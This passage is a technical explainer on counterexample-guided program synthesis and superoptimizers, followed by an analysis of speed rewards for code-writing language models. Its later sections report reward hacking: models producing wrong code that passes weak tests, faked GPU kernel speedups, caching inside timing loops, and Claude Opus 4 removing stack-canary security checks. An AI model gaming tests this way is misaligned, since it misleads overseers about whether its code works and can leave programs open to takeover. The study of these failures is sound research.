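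If no arrangement works on the stored inputs, Brahma reports failure, and the user can add components and try again. On most of the problems where Brahma's standard list of 12 components was not enough, it reported failure in under 100 seconds.

Gulwani and colleagues ran Brahma on the 25 problems from *Hacker's Delight* that were later used to test STOKE. Brahma solved all of them, including rounding up to a power of two, which took nine rounds and 225 seconds. Its solver does not favor programs that are nearly right, so the constant program has no advantage. The comparison with STOKE is not quite fair because Brahma's users supplied the components, and for the harder problems they added ones that they expected the solution to need. STOKE chose from a large share of the x86-64 instruction set without such help.

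Brahma spent most of its time finding candidates. Gulwani and colleagues report a verification time of 62 milliseconds on the power-of-two problem. The longest program, with 16 lines, took 46 minutes in all, and its verification time was 184 milliseconds. In this kind of search, a failed check takes little time, but finding the next candidate takes much longer, and each stored input makes the query for it larger.

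### What Souper keeps after a failed check

Sasnauskas and colleagues say that Souper uses an improved version of this method, but they describe handling a failed check differently from Brahma. When the solver finds that a candidate is not equivalent to the target, Souper adds constraints that stop the solver from producing "this particular circuit" again, where a circuit is one way of connecting the instructions. They do not say whether Souper also stores the input on which the candidate failed.

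If the solver returns the first of the six programs above and Souper blocks only that circuit, the search can still return the second and fourth, which also compute x − 1 and are wrong at x = 2. Souper could need three failed checks to reject these programs, whereas storing x = 2 as a test input rejects all three. Blocking is even less effective when a program contains a constant. If the constraint covers the constant's value as well as the connections, x + 5 and x + 6 count as different circuits, and the search may have to reject many such programs one by one.

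A stored input also stays useful for longer than a blocked circuit. Souper looks for the replacement with the fewest new instructions. It first tries programs with no new instructions, which can return only a constant or one of the inputs. If none works, it tries programs with one new instruction, then two, and so on. If the target clears the lowest set bit, the search would fail at zero and one and succeed at two. The target doesn't change, so a counterexample found at one instruction is still a valid test at two, whereas blocking a one-instruction circuit rules out no two-instruction programs.

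Souper may well have stored the inputs too, since its method builds on Gulwani's, but the published description shows only that it blocks the failed circuit. Sasnauskas and colleagues also write that the loop does well in practice, although in the worst case it is no better than trying every program.

Souper keeps its results from one compilation to the next. It stores each target it has processed with the replacement it found, or with a note that it found none. A stored result lets Souper skip the search for that target, but does not help with targets it has not seen.

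This version of Souper was already useful to compiler developers. It spent up to one minute on each of 15,846 distinct pieces of code from the Windows kernel and found more efficient versions of 935. Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler already had many of these optimizations. From the rest, its developers chose 40 that would apply often, generalized them, verified them again with a separate tool and added them to the compiler.

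### Later versions of Souper

By 2020, Souper had dropped the full search over line numbers. *Dataflow-based Pruning for Speeding up Superoptimization* (Mukherjee, Kant and colleagues, 2020) explains that this search did not work well even for modest numbers of instructions, because the formulas grew too fast and the solver often ran out of time. Finding large constants was already hard for the solver, and sometimes it could not find them and the instructions together.

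The newer Souper lists candidates roughly in order of cost but leaves their constants blank, such as C in x + C. It uses a counterexample-guided loop only to find these constants, and the loop has the same form as SKETCH's search for the value of a hole. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Gulwani's method for this loop, so we expect it to store failing inputs, but they do not describe the step in detail.

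Choosing good inputs makes this step much easier. The blog post *Synthesizing Constants* describes how Souper's developers replaced x with fixed values on both sides of an equation. With x = 0, the equation became 0 = 0, which did not constrain C. With x = −1, it became C = 0x00FFFF00, which was the answer. Most cases are less convenient, but the post reports that fixing some inputs in advance helps enormously in practice.

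Souper also uses tests to reject candidates, including incomplete ones, before it calls the solver. Suppose the target is x² + 1 and the candidate is x + C, where the constant C has not been chosen. For x = 3, the target returns 10, so C would have to be 7. For x = 1, the target returns 2, so C would have to be 1. No constant can be both, so these two tests reject every program of the form x + C.

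The same idea works when part of the program is missing. In the candidate x AND H, H stands for instructions that Souper has not chosen yet. For x = 3, the result is at most 3 whatever H is, because AND cannot set a bit that is 0 in x. The target returns 10, so Souper can skip every program of this form.

Souper tests candidates on 15 inputs, some random and some chosen by hand, such as 0, 1 and −1. Mukherjee and colleagues found that hand-picked inputs rejected more candidates than random ones, and that using more than about ten inputs brought little further benefit. Souper discards any input that violates the facts it has collected from the surrounding code. If those facts allow only a few values, it may have no inputs left, in which case the candidate goes to the solver. The paper describes a set of inputs chosen in advance and does not mention adding the solver's counterexamples to it.

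The researchers measured the effect on 269,113 targets from a standard collection of C and C++ programs. The baseline already tested complete candidates, so the comparison shows what Souper gained from also testing incomplete ones and from related checks that analyze the possible values of each bit.

| | Without the new checks | With the new checks |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 33.76 hours | 14.54 hours |
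| Targets with a cheaper replacement | 10,095 | 10,892 |
| Searches that ran out of time or memory | 36,757 | 21,682 |

The new checks took less than 3% of Souper's running time. They led to more successes because some searches that had run out of time could now finish.

### What each tool gains from a failed check

| Tool | What it keeps | How the search uses it | What the failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
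| STOKE | The failing input, as a test | Runs later candidates on it and adds their wrong bits to the cost | One proof attempt, as long as at least 5,000 test runs |
| Brahma | The failing input | Requires every later arrangement to be right on it | One check, usually quick, and a larger query for the next candidate |
| Souper, 2017 | A ban on the failed circuit | Keeps the solver from returning that circuit again | One check and another query, possibly for a circuit with the same fault |
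| Souper, 2020 | Inputs chosen in advance; the loop for constants follows Gulwani's method | Rejects complete and incomplete candidates before calling the solver | A solver call, which in the 2020 experiments could take up to 20 seconds |

STOKE and Brahma both store counterexamples but use them differently. Brahma's solver cannot return a program that fails on a stored input, so each input removes wrong arrangements before the search reaches them. STOKE's random edits can still produce such programs, and STOKE has to run each one to find out that it is wrong. This is practical because a run takes only 2 microseconds. STOKE's method also works for programs that would be hard for the solver to build, because STOKE only has to run them.

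Brahma uses a stored input only as a test that a program must pass. STOKE also uses it as part of the score that guides its search, so a badly chosen test can make a poor candidate look promising. However, neither tool can return a program that fails a stored test.

### Other superoptimizers

The version of Massalin's superoptimizer that relied on tests alone could not produce counterexamples, so its tests never changed. AHA, a later tool based on her idea, also relied on tests alone. When Gulwani and colleagues ran AHA on their 25 problems, it often returned several programs that had passed its tests, up to nine for one problem, and they had to verify these to find a correct one. It timed out on 12 problems.

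Bansal and Aiken's 2006 superoptimizer added the missing check. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, it ran candidates directly on the processor, in a protected environment, and sent the few that passed every test to a SAT solver. It handled targets of up to six instructions and replacements of up to three, and it saved the optimizations it found in a database so that a compiler could look them up without repeating the search. STOKE also tests first and proves afterwards, but Schkufza and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a random one to reach longer programs.

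LENS, an algorithm from 2016, uses counterexamples to organize an exhaustive search. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, it groups programs that behave identically on all the current tests and treats each group as a single program. In the earlier 4-bit example, x − 1 and x XOR 1 would share a group as long as all the tests were odd numbers, and an even counterexample would separate them. Older tools of this kind restarted the search after each counterexample, but LENS continues without re-examining programs it has already ruled out. It also leaves out counterexamples that would put the programs into much the same states as an existing test, since these would slow down every later comparison and separate few programs.

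## How many counterexamples are needed, and what does the finished test suite prove?

The length of a counterexample-guided search depends on how many wrong candidates each new test removes. In published experiments, a few dozen tests have often been enough to pick a correct program out of trillions.

### When the loop must stop

Because each counterexample removes at least one candidate, a search over N candidates must stop after at most N failures. Solar-Lezama and colleagues give another limit. A program with m input bits has 2^m possible inputs, and each can be a counterexample only once because every later candidate is already right on it, so there can be at most 2^m counterexamples. Once all 2^m inputs are in the suite, any candidate that passes is correct.

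These limits are far too large to predict running time. One round of AES takes a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key, so it has 2^256 possible inputs. SKETCH had 2^32,768 ways to fill in the tables, but it finished after 655 iterations.

Both limits assume that the loop keeps all its tests. Suppose the search in the 4-bit example kept only its latest counterexample and went back to the top of its list of programs each time. The constant program would fail at x = 3, which would become the only test. The search would then reach x − 1, which fails at x = 0. With x = 0 as the only test, the constant program would pass again, and the search would alternate between these two wrong programs forever. Any method that discards old tests, as some ways of training language models do, can get stuck in a cycle like this.

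Even when the loop is guaranteed to stop, it may take a long time. Jha and Seshia prove that synthesis over finite domains is NP-hard for a large class of methods that learn from an oracle's answers. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the problem's size.

With infinitely many candidates, the loop may run forever. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers and the target accepts all of them. The search tries programs that accept only the numbers up to some limit, starting with a limit of 0 and raising it after each failure. Each counterexample rules out only finitely many limits, so there is always another to try. Even if the program that accepts everything is also a candidate, a search that tries all the limits first will never reach it.

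### Does the kind of counterexample matter?

Jha and Seshia ask which infinite sets of programs a counterexample-guided method can handle, and whether better counterexamples would let it handle more. They call the part that proposes programs the *learner* and the part that answers its queries, such as an equivalence checker or a person, the *oracle*. Their theory describes a program by the set of its behaviours, and it covers programs for which an algorithm can decide whether any given behaviour is in that set. It also assumes that the oracle always answers correctly.

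In this theory, the learner receives *positive examples*, which are behaviours of a correct program, and counterexamples that refute its proposals. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always proposes the same correct program. It does not have to detect that it has reached that point, so success here is weaker than the loop's "proved" exit.

Jha and Seshia compare three oracles. The first returns any counterexample, the second returns the smallest one, and the third, called history-bounded, returns only counterexamples no larger than the positive examples the learner has already seen. They also compare learners with unlimited and limited memory.

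| Oracle returns | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest counterexample | Succeeds on the same sets of programs as with arbitrary counterexamples | Same result |
| Only history-bounded counterexamples | Succeeds on strictly fewer sets of programs | Succeeds on some sets where arbitrary counterexamples fail, and fails on some where they succeed |

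The programs with limits show why a history-bounded oracle can be weaker than an arbitrary one. Suppose the target accepts either every whole number or only those up to some unknown limit, and the positive examples eventually include every number it accepts. With an arbitrary oracle, the learner can first propose that there is no limit. If the target has a limit, say 40, the oracle returns a number above 40. This counterexample shows that a limit exists, so the learner then proposes the largest positive example so far as the limit, which is correct once 40 appears.

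A history-bounded oracle could never return that counterexample, because every number the target rejects is above 40 and every positive example is at most 40. The learner would have only positive examples, which always fit both a limit at the largest number seen so far and no limit at all.

An oracle that always returns the smallest counterexample gives the learner no extra power, because the learner can find that counterexample itself. If the oracle returns 900, the learner can ask about programs that each accept only one number, starting with 0 and counting up, until the oracle refutes one.

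The limited-memory result is more surprising, since a restricted oracle can help a learner with limited memory. This is probably because the oracle's answers depend on earlier examples, including ones the learner has discarded, so they give back some of the lost information.

The discussion so far leaves open how quickly the loop stops. Even in the 4-bit example, the loop would have taken three calls instead of four if the verifier had always returned the largest counterexample. For STOKE and Brahma, the number of calls is the main question, because they search finite sets, where the loop is certain to stop.

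### The fewest tests that identify a program

When the set C of possible programs is finite, Jha and Seshia relate the number of counterexamples to the *teaching dimension* of C, a measure from machine learning theory. In this setting, a teacher who knows the right program tries to identify it to a learner who knows C, using as few examples as possible. For a program c in C, let t(c) be the size of the smallest set of examples that c fits and no other program in C does. The teaching dimension is the largest t(c), which is the number of examples needed for the hardest program to teach.

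In the 4-bit example, the single input x = 6 does the whole job:

| Program | Output at x = 6 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| x shifted right by one | 3 |
| x − 1 | 5 |
| x XOR 1 | 7 |
| x AND 14 | 6 |
| x AND (x − 1), equivalent to the target | 4 |

All six outputs differ, so this one example identifies any of the programs, and the set has a teaching dimension of 1. The inputs 10, 12 and 14 also work. Odd numbers don't, because x − 1 agrees with the target on all of them. Zero and the powers of two don't either, because the target and the constant program both return 0 there.

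The loop ended with four tests, 0, 1, 2 and 3, because a verifier looks for an input that refutes the current candidate and ignores the other candidates. When it refuted the constant program, it could have returned any of 11 counterexamples. Four of these, 6, 10, 12 and 14, would each also have eliminated every other wrong candidate, and the next verifier call would have been the final proof.

Jha and Seshia state that the teaching dimension of a finite set of programs is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples a CEGIS method needs to terminate on an arbitrary program from that set. This is best read as a bound on the number needed when examples alone must identify the program, because a verifier can end a run much earlier by proving a candidate correct.

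Suppose the candidates are the program that always returns 0 and the 16 programs that each return 1 on exactly one 4-bit input. To identify the constant program from examples alone, a teacher has to show all 16 inputs, since any input left out could be the one where the answer is 1. The teaching dimension is therefore 16. Yet a search that tries the constant program first needs at most one counterexample. If the constant program is correct, the verifier proves it. If it is wrong, the only possible counterexample is the input where the target returns 1, which identifies the target.

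The teaching dimension also depends on which programs the set contains. It is 1 for the six programs above and 16 for the set of all functions from 4-bit inputs to 4-bit outputs, where any input missing from the suite could have any output.

### How many rounds real searches take

In SKETCH, each round adds one test, so the number of rounds equals the size of the final suite. The SKETCH figures below come from Solar-Lezama and colleagues. For Brahma, the number of candidates is a lower bound that counts only the possible orders of the components, and many of these programs behave identically.

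| Problem | Candidates | Possible inputs | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKETCH: parity of a 32-bit number | 2^45 | 2^32 | 24 |
| SKETCH: dividing polynomials, 15-bit input | 2^90 | 2^15 | 4 |
| SKETCH: counting the 1s in a 16-bit number | 2^173 | 2^16 | 21 |
| SKETCH: reversing a 64-bit number | 2^522 | 2^64 | 59 |
| SKETCH: error-detection code with the largest tables | 2^8,192 | 2^32 | 511 |
| SKETCH: AES main round | 2^32,768 | 2^256 | 655 |
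| Brahma: 17 problems with its standard components | over 479 million each | 2^32 or 2^64 | 2 to 14 |
| Brahma: upper half of a 64-bit product | over 20 trillion | 2^64 | 11 |

Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the number of rounds grows roughly linearly with the number of unknown bits and does not track the size of the input space. A simple model explains this by assuming that each test removes a fixed share of the remaining wrong candidates. The number of tests then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which for a sketch is the number of unknown bits.

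*Program Synthesis*, a research group's overview of its project, estimates that one ordinary input rules out about 90% of the remaining candidates. At that rate, a sketch with 45 unknown bits, and therefore 35 trillion completions, would need about 14 tests. SKETCH's parity benchmark has 45 unknown bits whatever the length of the number. It took 4 rounds for 4-bit numbers, 7 for 8-bit, 10 for 16-bit and 24 for 32-bit. The estimate is on the right scale, but input length clearly matters too. Still, the number of rounds grew only sixfold from the 4-bit to the 32-bit version, while the number of possible inputs grew by a factor of 268 million.

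An experiment with the 1-counting program gives more direct evidence that the number of rounds depends on the unknowns. Each step of the program uses two masks, which are constants that select certain bits. With both masks unknown, SKETCH took 31 rounds. When the sketch required the two masks in each step to be the same, it took 16. When the sketch supplied the masks and the number of steps, it took 3.

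The number of rounds doesn't predict the total time well, though. When the researchers supplied the shift amounts instead, the rounds fell only from 31 to 28, but the total time fell from 1,594 seconds to 20. The suite was almost as large, but each query was far easier to solve.

Tests also differ in how much information their outputs give. Three of Brahma's problems have three-line solutions that return only yes or no, such as whether two numbers have the same number of leading zeros. These took 14, 7 and 9 rounds, while three others with three-line solutions that return 32-bit numbers took 2, 2 and 3. A yes-or-no test divides the candidates into at most two groups, so a wrong program has a fair chance of passing by luck.

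By the same reasoning, SKETCH needed at least about 256 tests to determine the AES tables from examples alone, because it had 32,768 bits to find and each test gives 128 bits of output. The 655 tests it used are reasonable by that standard, at about 2.6 times the minimum.

Counterexamples can also guide searches that propose programs without a solver. *Genetic programming* keeps a population of programs, alters and combines them, and favours those that pass more tests. In *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, Krawiec, Błądek and Swan (2017) built the tests from counterexamples that an SMT solver returned. On a set of synthesis benchmarks, their method typically found correct programs faster and with fewer tests than the approaches they compared it with.

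### What the suite rules out

CEGIS is efficient only if a small set of inputs covers the corner cases, so that any candidate that is right on those inputs is right on all inputs. This is an empirical hypothesis about the candidates in one search space, and it does not cover programs from outside that space.

The program "return 2 if x is 3, otherwise return 0" was not in the 4-bit search. It passes all four stored tests (x = 0, 1, 2 and 3) but is wrong on 10 of the 16 inputs, because the target returns a nonzero value on 11 inputs and the program matches it on only one of those. About 281 trillion functions (16^12) agree with the target on the four tests, and only one of them agrees on all 16 inputs.

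A more efficient suite would still accept some wrong programs. The input x = 6 rejects all five wrong candidates in the search, but the program "return 4 if x is 6, otherwise return 0" passes that test and is wrong on 10 inputs. A minimal suite contains only the tests needed to reject one set of candidates, so it can miss wrong programs outside that set.

The suite may not even reject every wrong candidate in its own search space. If the loop ends because no candidate is left, every program in the space fails at least one test. If it ends with a proof, the suite is certain to reject only the candidates that the verifier refuted along the way. For example, five of Brahma's six arrangements of "subtract one" and "AND" pass the test x = 1. If the solver returned a correct arrangement first, the verifier would prove it and the run would end with that single test, which three wrong arrangements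 also pass.

The guarantee comes from the verifier's last proof, which covers only one program. Without the verifier, the finished suite is an ordinary test suite. Passing it is evidence that a new program is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on where the program came from. A suite built while STOKE optimized a function rejects the kinds of wrong programs that STOKE's random edits tend to produce. A language model asked to speed up the same function may make different mistakes, which the suite may not catch.

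Failing a test is more conclusive than passing one. Any program that fails a stored test is wrong, as long as the specification stays the same. If the specification changes, a stored test may reject a correct program. For example, the test x = 0 for signum would wrongly reject the two-step candidate if the new specification excluded zero.

### Will the tests catch other programs' mistakes?

A grown suite is still likely to be useful elsewhere, because an ordinary input is a valid test for any program meant to do the same job. Counterexamples also often expose mistakes that many programs share, as x = 0 did in the 4-bit example. The finished suite works on a different search too, where it rejects all four wrong arrangements in Brahma's set, three because they return 15 at x = 0 and one because it returns 1 at x = 1.

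Boundary values such as zero are useful for the same reason. Programs that take a shortcut often fail where its assumption stops holding, and different shortcuts can share an assumption. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that hand-picked inputs such as 0, 1 and −1 rejected more of Souper's candidates than random inputs did. But those candidates were short sequences of arithmetic and logical operations, where a mistake usually affects many inputs.

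Even within one search, some counterexamples apply to only some of the candidates and so remove fewer of them. When several parts of a program run at the same time, a failure may depend on the *schedule*, the order in which their steps interleave. *Program Synthesis* explains that a schedule that breaks one candidate may order statements that another candidate does not contain.

Programs with special cases for particular inputs are harder still to catch. "Return 2 if x is 3, otherwise return 0" shares no general mistake with x − 1 or x XOR 1. It passes the stored tests because it contains their answers, and a suite built to reject arithmetic shortcuts need not include an input that exposes it. A verifier would refute it and could add, say, x = 5 to the suite, but a program with one more special case would pass again. With 4-bit inputs, this could continue until the suite held all 11 inputs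 on which the target's output is not 0. With 32-bit inputs, there could be billions of such inputs, too many to add one at a time. The suite can stay small only if the source of candidates rarely produces programs of this kind.

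## Which wrong programs does a speed reward with fixed tests pay for?

A speed reward reinforces incorrect programs that pass the tests as well as correct programs. Which mistakes survive training depends on how strong the tests are and how much faster each mistake makes the program.

### Nine tests per program

Wei and colleagues trained their model, SuperCoder, on 7,872 C programs from an archive of programming-contest submissions, averaging 130 lines of assembly code each. On 200 separate programs, training raised the share of candidates that passed all tests from 61.4% to 95.0%. The average speedup over the compiler's code rose from 1.10× to 1.46×. These averages count every failed or slower candidate as 1×.

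Much of the speedup is probably real. A reward of zero for any failure pushes hard towards correct code, and the speedups are modest, with a median of 1.35× and a 75th percentile of 1.64×. But the evaluation used the same kind of tests as the training, so the 95.0% of candidates that passed may include some incorrect ones.

The suites have only about nine tests per program. If the tests were drawn at random, they would have a 39% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in ten, and a 91% chance of missing a fault that affects one in a hundred.

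Wei and colleagues took the test inputs from a 2022 collection of contest problems and got the expected outputs by running each original program. The specification is therefore whatever the original program does, including its bugs, and many of the originals were wrong answers to their contest problems.

The tests stay hidden from the model, and in the main training run the model went through the 7,872 programs only once, so it had little chance to memorize the right outputs for a particular program. But it could learn a general habit, such as using smaller numbers or leaving out rare cases, that tends to pass tests of this kind.

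Choosing the fastest of several outputs further favors wrong programs that pass the tests. Wei and colleagues had SuperCoder write eight candidates and kept the fastest one that passed, which raised the average speedup from 1.46× to 1.93×. If one of the eight is wrong but passes, it is often the fastest because it skips work that a correct program must do.

### What coverage shows

Wei and colleagues rely on tests because no equivalence checker can handle their programs, and they argue that the tests cover the programs well. On the 200 evaluation programs, the tests run an average of 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches (the possible outcomes of each condition).

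High coverage rules out some false passes. If a candidate omits a whole section of the program that affects the output, a test that covers that section will usually fail. But on average, about one branch outcome in eight never occurs in the tests, and a candidate can drop code that runs only on that outcome without losing any reward. Dropping this code is a legitimate optimization if no allowed input can reach it, which may be true of some of it, but the coverage figure doesn't distinguish unreachable code from code that the tests missed.

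Coverage also doesn't measure which values pass through a line, as the sixteen-bit candidate for signum showed. Suppose the target adds up a list of numbers, each at most 10,000, and keeps a 64-bit total. A candidate that uses 32-bit totals can process twice as many at once with each vector instruction. It is wrong only when the total exceeds 2,147,483,647, which takes at least 214,749 numbers. A test with five numbers runs every line and every branch of the target, and the candidate passes it.

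Coverage of the target also leaves out any branches that the candidate adds. For one of its collections of programs, *SysLLMatic* (2025), which describes a system that uses language models to speed up software, measures how much of the rewritten code the tests run. This measurement would reveal an untested special case in a candidate, but not the 32-bit total.

### Removing a safety check

Wei and colleagues sorted the changes that another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, made to the 200 evaluation programs. In roughly a quarter of them, Claude removed the *stack canary*, a secret value that compiler-generated code places in memory next to a function's local data and checks before the function returns. If an input is too long for its reserved space and overwrites the canary, the program stops. Without the check, the function may return to an address that came from the input, which is a classic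 way to take over a program.

A test can detect the removal of a canary check only if its input overflows a buffer. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for a name and the contest rules limit names to 15 characters. Every valid test leaves the canary intact, so both versions print the same output, and the one without the check does slightly less work.

An equivalence checker might also accept the version without the canary. STOKE's checker compares only the registers and memory that later code reads, and the canary's location is not among them. If the specification allows only names of up to 15 characters, a checker can correctly prove the two versions equivalent. If it allows longer names and includes stopping safely in the target's behaviour, the checker can return a 40-character name as a counterexample. The removal therefore gets through because of a gap in the specification, and adding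 valid inputs to the test suite will never expose it.

Wei and colleagues found that some of GPT-4o's failed assembly programs lacked the instructions that set up the stack canary, which often made them crash. A program that crashes scores zero, while one that removes both the setup and the check passes the tests and is rewarded for its speedup. The breakdown by type of change covers only Claude's outputs, so how often SuperCoder removes canaries is unknown.

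Training on speed can also remove code whose purpose the tests don't check. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its models learned to drop class wrappers and unused interface code. These slow the program, but other software may need them to call it. The training tests accepted a bare program that reads input and prints output, so nothing discouraged the change.

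### When does a shortcut pay?

Suppose that honest optimization gets an average reward of 1.4, and that a shortcut gets 3 when the tests miss it and 0 when they catch it. If the tests catch the shortcut on a share q of tasks, its average reward is 3 × (1 − q). That is 1.5 at q = 50%, which is more than honest optimization gets, and 1.2 at q = 60%, which is less. The two average rewards are equal at q = 1 − 1.4/3, or about 53%.

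A shortcut with speedup s earns more reward on average than honest optimization with speedup h if the tests catch it on less than a fraction 1 − h/s of tasks. The table uses h = 1.4. Its last two columns assume random tests and a shortcut that is wrong on the same share of inputs in every task.

| Shortcut's speedup | Pays until tests catch it on | Largest share of wrong inputs that still pays, 9 tests | The same, 100 tests |
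|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 7% of tasks | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 2× | 30% | 3.9% | 0.36% |
| 3× | 53% | 8.1% | 0.76% |
| 10× | 86% | 20% | 1.9% |
| 50× | 97% | 33% | 3.5% |

With nine tests, a shortcut with a 3× speedup can be wrong on one input in thirteen and still be the better choice. With a hundred tests, it has to be right on more than 99% of inputs to be the better choice. More tests help, but whatever the speedup, a shortcut whose errors are rare enough is still the better choice.

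This calculation assumes that honest attempts always pass, which overstates their average reward. SuperCoder's starting model passed the tests on only 61.4% of programs. If its honest attempts pass at that rate and earn 1.4 when they do, they average 0.86, and the 3× shortcut earns a higher average reward as long as the tests catch it on fewer than 71% of tasks. At a 95% pass rate for honest attempts, this threshold falls to 56%. Shortcuts therefore have the largest advantage early in training, when the model still breaks much of the code it tries to improve.

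The average across tasks can also mislead. A model can earn more reward from a shortcut that would fail on most tasks if it can tell from the program where the tests tend to miss that shortcut, for instance because the problem's usual inputs are short, and uses it only on those tasks.

Training can reinforce a shortcut only if the shortcut turns up and is much faster than correct code. Both happen with kernels, the programs that run single operations on a graphics processor (GPU). *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which language-model agents search for fast kernels. On one problem, the best kernel was correct on every input size in the benchmark and ran 1.62 times as fast as the baseline, but it overflowed its 16-bit number format on extreme input values. The team discarded it and fell back to a kernel that ran at about 0.48 times the baseline's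 speed. Under a reward like SuperCoder's, the faulty kernel would have received a higher average reward than the fallback unless the tests caught it on more than 70% of tasks.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, released a system that used language models to write GPU kernels. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), some kernels from such systems passed on a benchmark's inputs but failed on other inputs of the same declared kind, and their speedups of 50 to 120 times were false. These kernels skipped operations that looked redundant on the benchmark, made assumptions about the weights, or returned fixed outputs for particular inputs. With speedups that large, taking a shortcut increases the average reward until the tests catch it on 97% to 99% of tasks.

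Some cheating does not depend on the test inputs, so adding more inputs does not prevent it. *PerfAgent* (2026), which studies agents that speed up whole software projects, reports that the most common hack was to store results inside the timing loop so that repeated runs took almost no time.

### How often do accepted programs turn out to be wrong?

The term "false-positive rate" can mean the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which determines whether a shortcut increases the expected reward. It can also mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which determines how much of the reward goes to wrong code. This second rate can be small even with poor tests if the model rarely makes mistakes.

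*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) gives both for programs that language models rewrote. Dristi and Dwyer asked six models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o, to rewrite Python programs from three standard collections. Half of the requests asked for faster code and half for simpler code. The prompts told the models to return the program unchanged if they could not safely improve it.

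Dristi and Dwyer then used *differential fuzzing*, which runs the original and the rewrite on many automatically generated inputs. They used 1,000 inputs for whole programs and 2,000 for single functions, all within each problem's rules. Of the 3,538 rewrites that ran, 933 gave a different output from the original at least once. About 22% of those (202) passed the collections' own tests.

If all the rewrites that matched on every generated input also passed the original tests, then 2,807 programs passed those tests and about 7% of them were wrong. The true share may be higher, since even a few thousand inputs can miss rare faults.

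The size of the suite made little difference. The collection with about 21 tests per problem missed 22.4% of the wrong rewrites, and the one with three tests per problem missed 21.7%. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests mostly repeat the same paths through the program. The random-test table above therefore overstates what more tests of the same kind would achieve.

Other checks found fewer wrong programs:

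| Source | Accepted programs | Stronger check | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dristi and Dwyer | Rewrites for speed or simplicity | 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs each | 202 of about 2,807 (7%) |
| *SysLLMatic* | Rewrites for speed | People read the code | 1 of 145 (0.7%) |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | Bug fixes that differed from the reference | A contest site's full hidden tests | 4 of 216 (1.9%) |

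The wrong program in *SysLLMatic* had lost its core function, which a reader can spot at once. A total that overflows on long lists is much harder to notice, so 0.7% is probably an underestimate. The tasks in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) did not require faster code, and the paper checked programs with a second fixed suite, though a larger one. It also cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 programs from LiveCodeBench, a widely used set of coding problems.

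None of these models had trained on a speed reward, so the figures describe the mistakes a policy might start with. Dristi and Dwyer found that the tests caught 78% of wrong rewrites. A shortcut caught that often earns more reward than honest code only if it is about 4.6 times as fast, so most ordinary mistakes would earn less. But training reinforces the mistakes that earn more. A kind of mistake that the tests never catch earns more than honest code if it is even slightly faster, even if that kind makes up only a small part of the 22% that the tests missed.

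### Repairing the tests first

Chambon and colleagues, at Meta, concluded that the tests had to improve before a reward for speed could work. They started with the Python solutions from the same 2022 collection that supplied SuperCoder's test inputs. One of the two problems they found was that the original tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of 10 to 100 milliseconds in the test system could hide any difference in speed between two programs. Adding a speed reward on these tests improved their main measure of fast, correct code by at most 5%.

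The original tests also accepted wrong programs. The collection includes wrong submissions by human contestants, and Chambon and colleagues measured how many of them passed the tests. For 81 of the 257 problems they sampled, the tests accepted more than 5% of the wrong submissions. Earlier studies they cite had also found that many of the collection's generated inputs were invalid under their problems' rules.

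To build better tests, they had a language model write ten short input-generating programs per problem and drew 15 inputs from each program. They got the expected outputs from human solutions rather than from the model, running up to ten that had passed the original tests, and kept a set of 15 only if at least two solutions agreed on every output. This produced 430,215 new correctness tests, about 110 per problem. A separate batch of 352,740 tests used larger inputs to measure speed.

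Before any filtering, the new correctness tests had the following effect on the 257 problems:

| | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong submissions accepted, mean per problem | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Wrong submissions accepted, median problem | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| Problems that accept more than 5% of wrong submissions | 81 | 27 |
| Problems that accept more than 20% | 43 | 8 |
| Correct submissions accepted, mean per problem | 99.99% | 89.98% |

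The last row shows that a tenth of the solutions labelled correct failed the new tests, for reasons that varied by problem. On one problem, the new tests removed every false pass and rejected only three solutions labelled correct, which turned out to have bugs. On another, the generated inputs were so large that most correct solutions ran out of time, and their pass rate fell to 12%. On a third, a generated input broke the problem's rules, and about half of the correct solutions failed.

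A bad test does harm in training because it gives a correct program a reward of zero. Chambon and colleagues therefore filtered the tests, the solutions and the problems in turn:

- They removed new tests on which more than 20% of correct solutions timed out, or more than 40% crashed or gave the wrong output. Caps on these removals kept most of each problem's new tests in place.
- They took a solution off the correct list if it failed the remaining tests, and off the wrong list if it passed them all.
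- They dropped a problem if fewer than five correct solutions were left, if more than a quarter of them had failed, or if the tests still accepted more than 5% of the original wrong submissions.

These steps cut the pool from 3,928 problems to 3,061. Later requirements, mainly that running times vary enough to measure, left 1,302. The filters make the training problems look better tested than contest problems in general, because a problem with many false passes was removed when the model could not generate usable tests for it.

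Chambon and colleagues' strongest runs replaced a reward proportional to speedup with a pass-or-fail reward, which required a program to be correct and to rank among the faster human solutions. An absurdly fast program therefore earns no more than one that just reaches the required rank. A shortcut gains nothing if the policy's honest code always reaches that rank, but if honest code reaches it only 30% of the time, a shortcut that always reaches it earns more reward on average until the tests catch it on 70% of tasks.

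On the 302 test problems used by Chambon and colleagues, speed training raised the share of a 32-billion-parameter model's programs that were both correct and as fast as the faster half of human solutions from 30.7% to 50.4%, without reducing correctness overall. On LiveCodeBench's hard problems, correctness dropped from 29.8% to about 25.8%. With ten attempts per problem, one of the two speed-trained models solved as many as before, and the other slightly fewer. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the difference between those problems and the training set. These figures do not rule out another possible cause, that the model learned to leave out rare cases.

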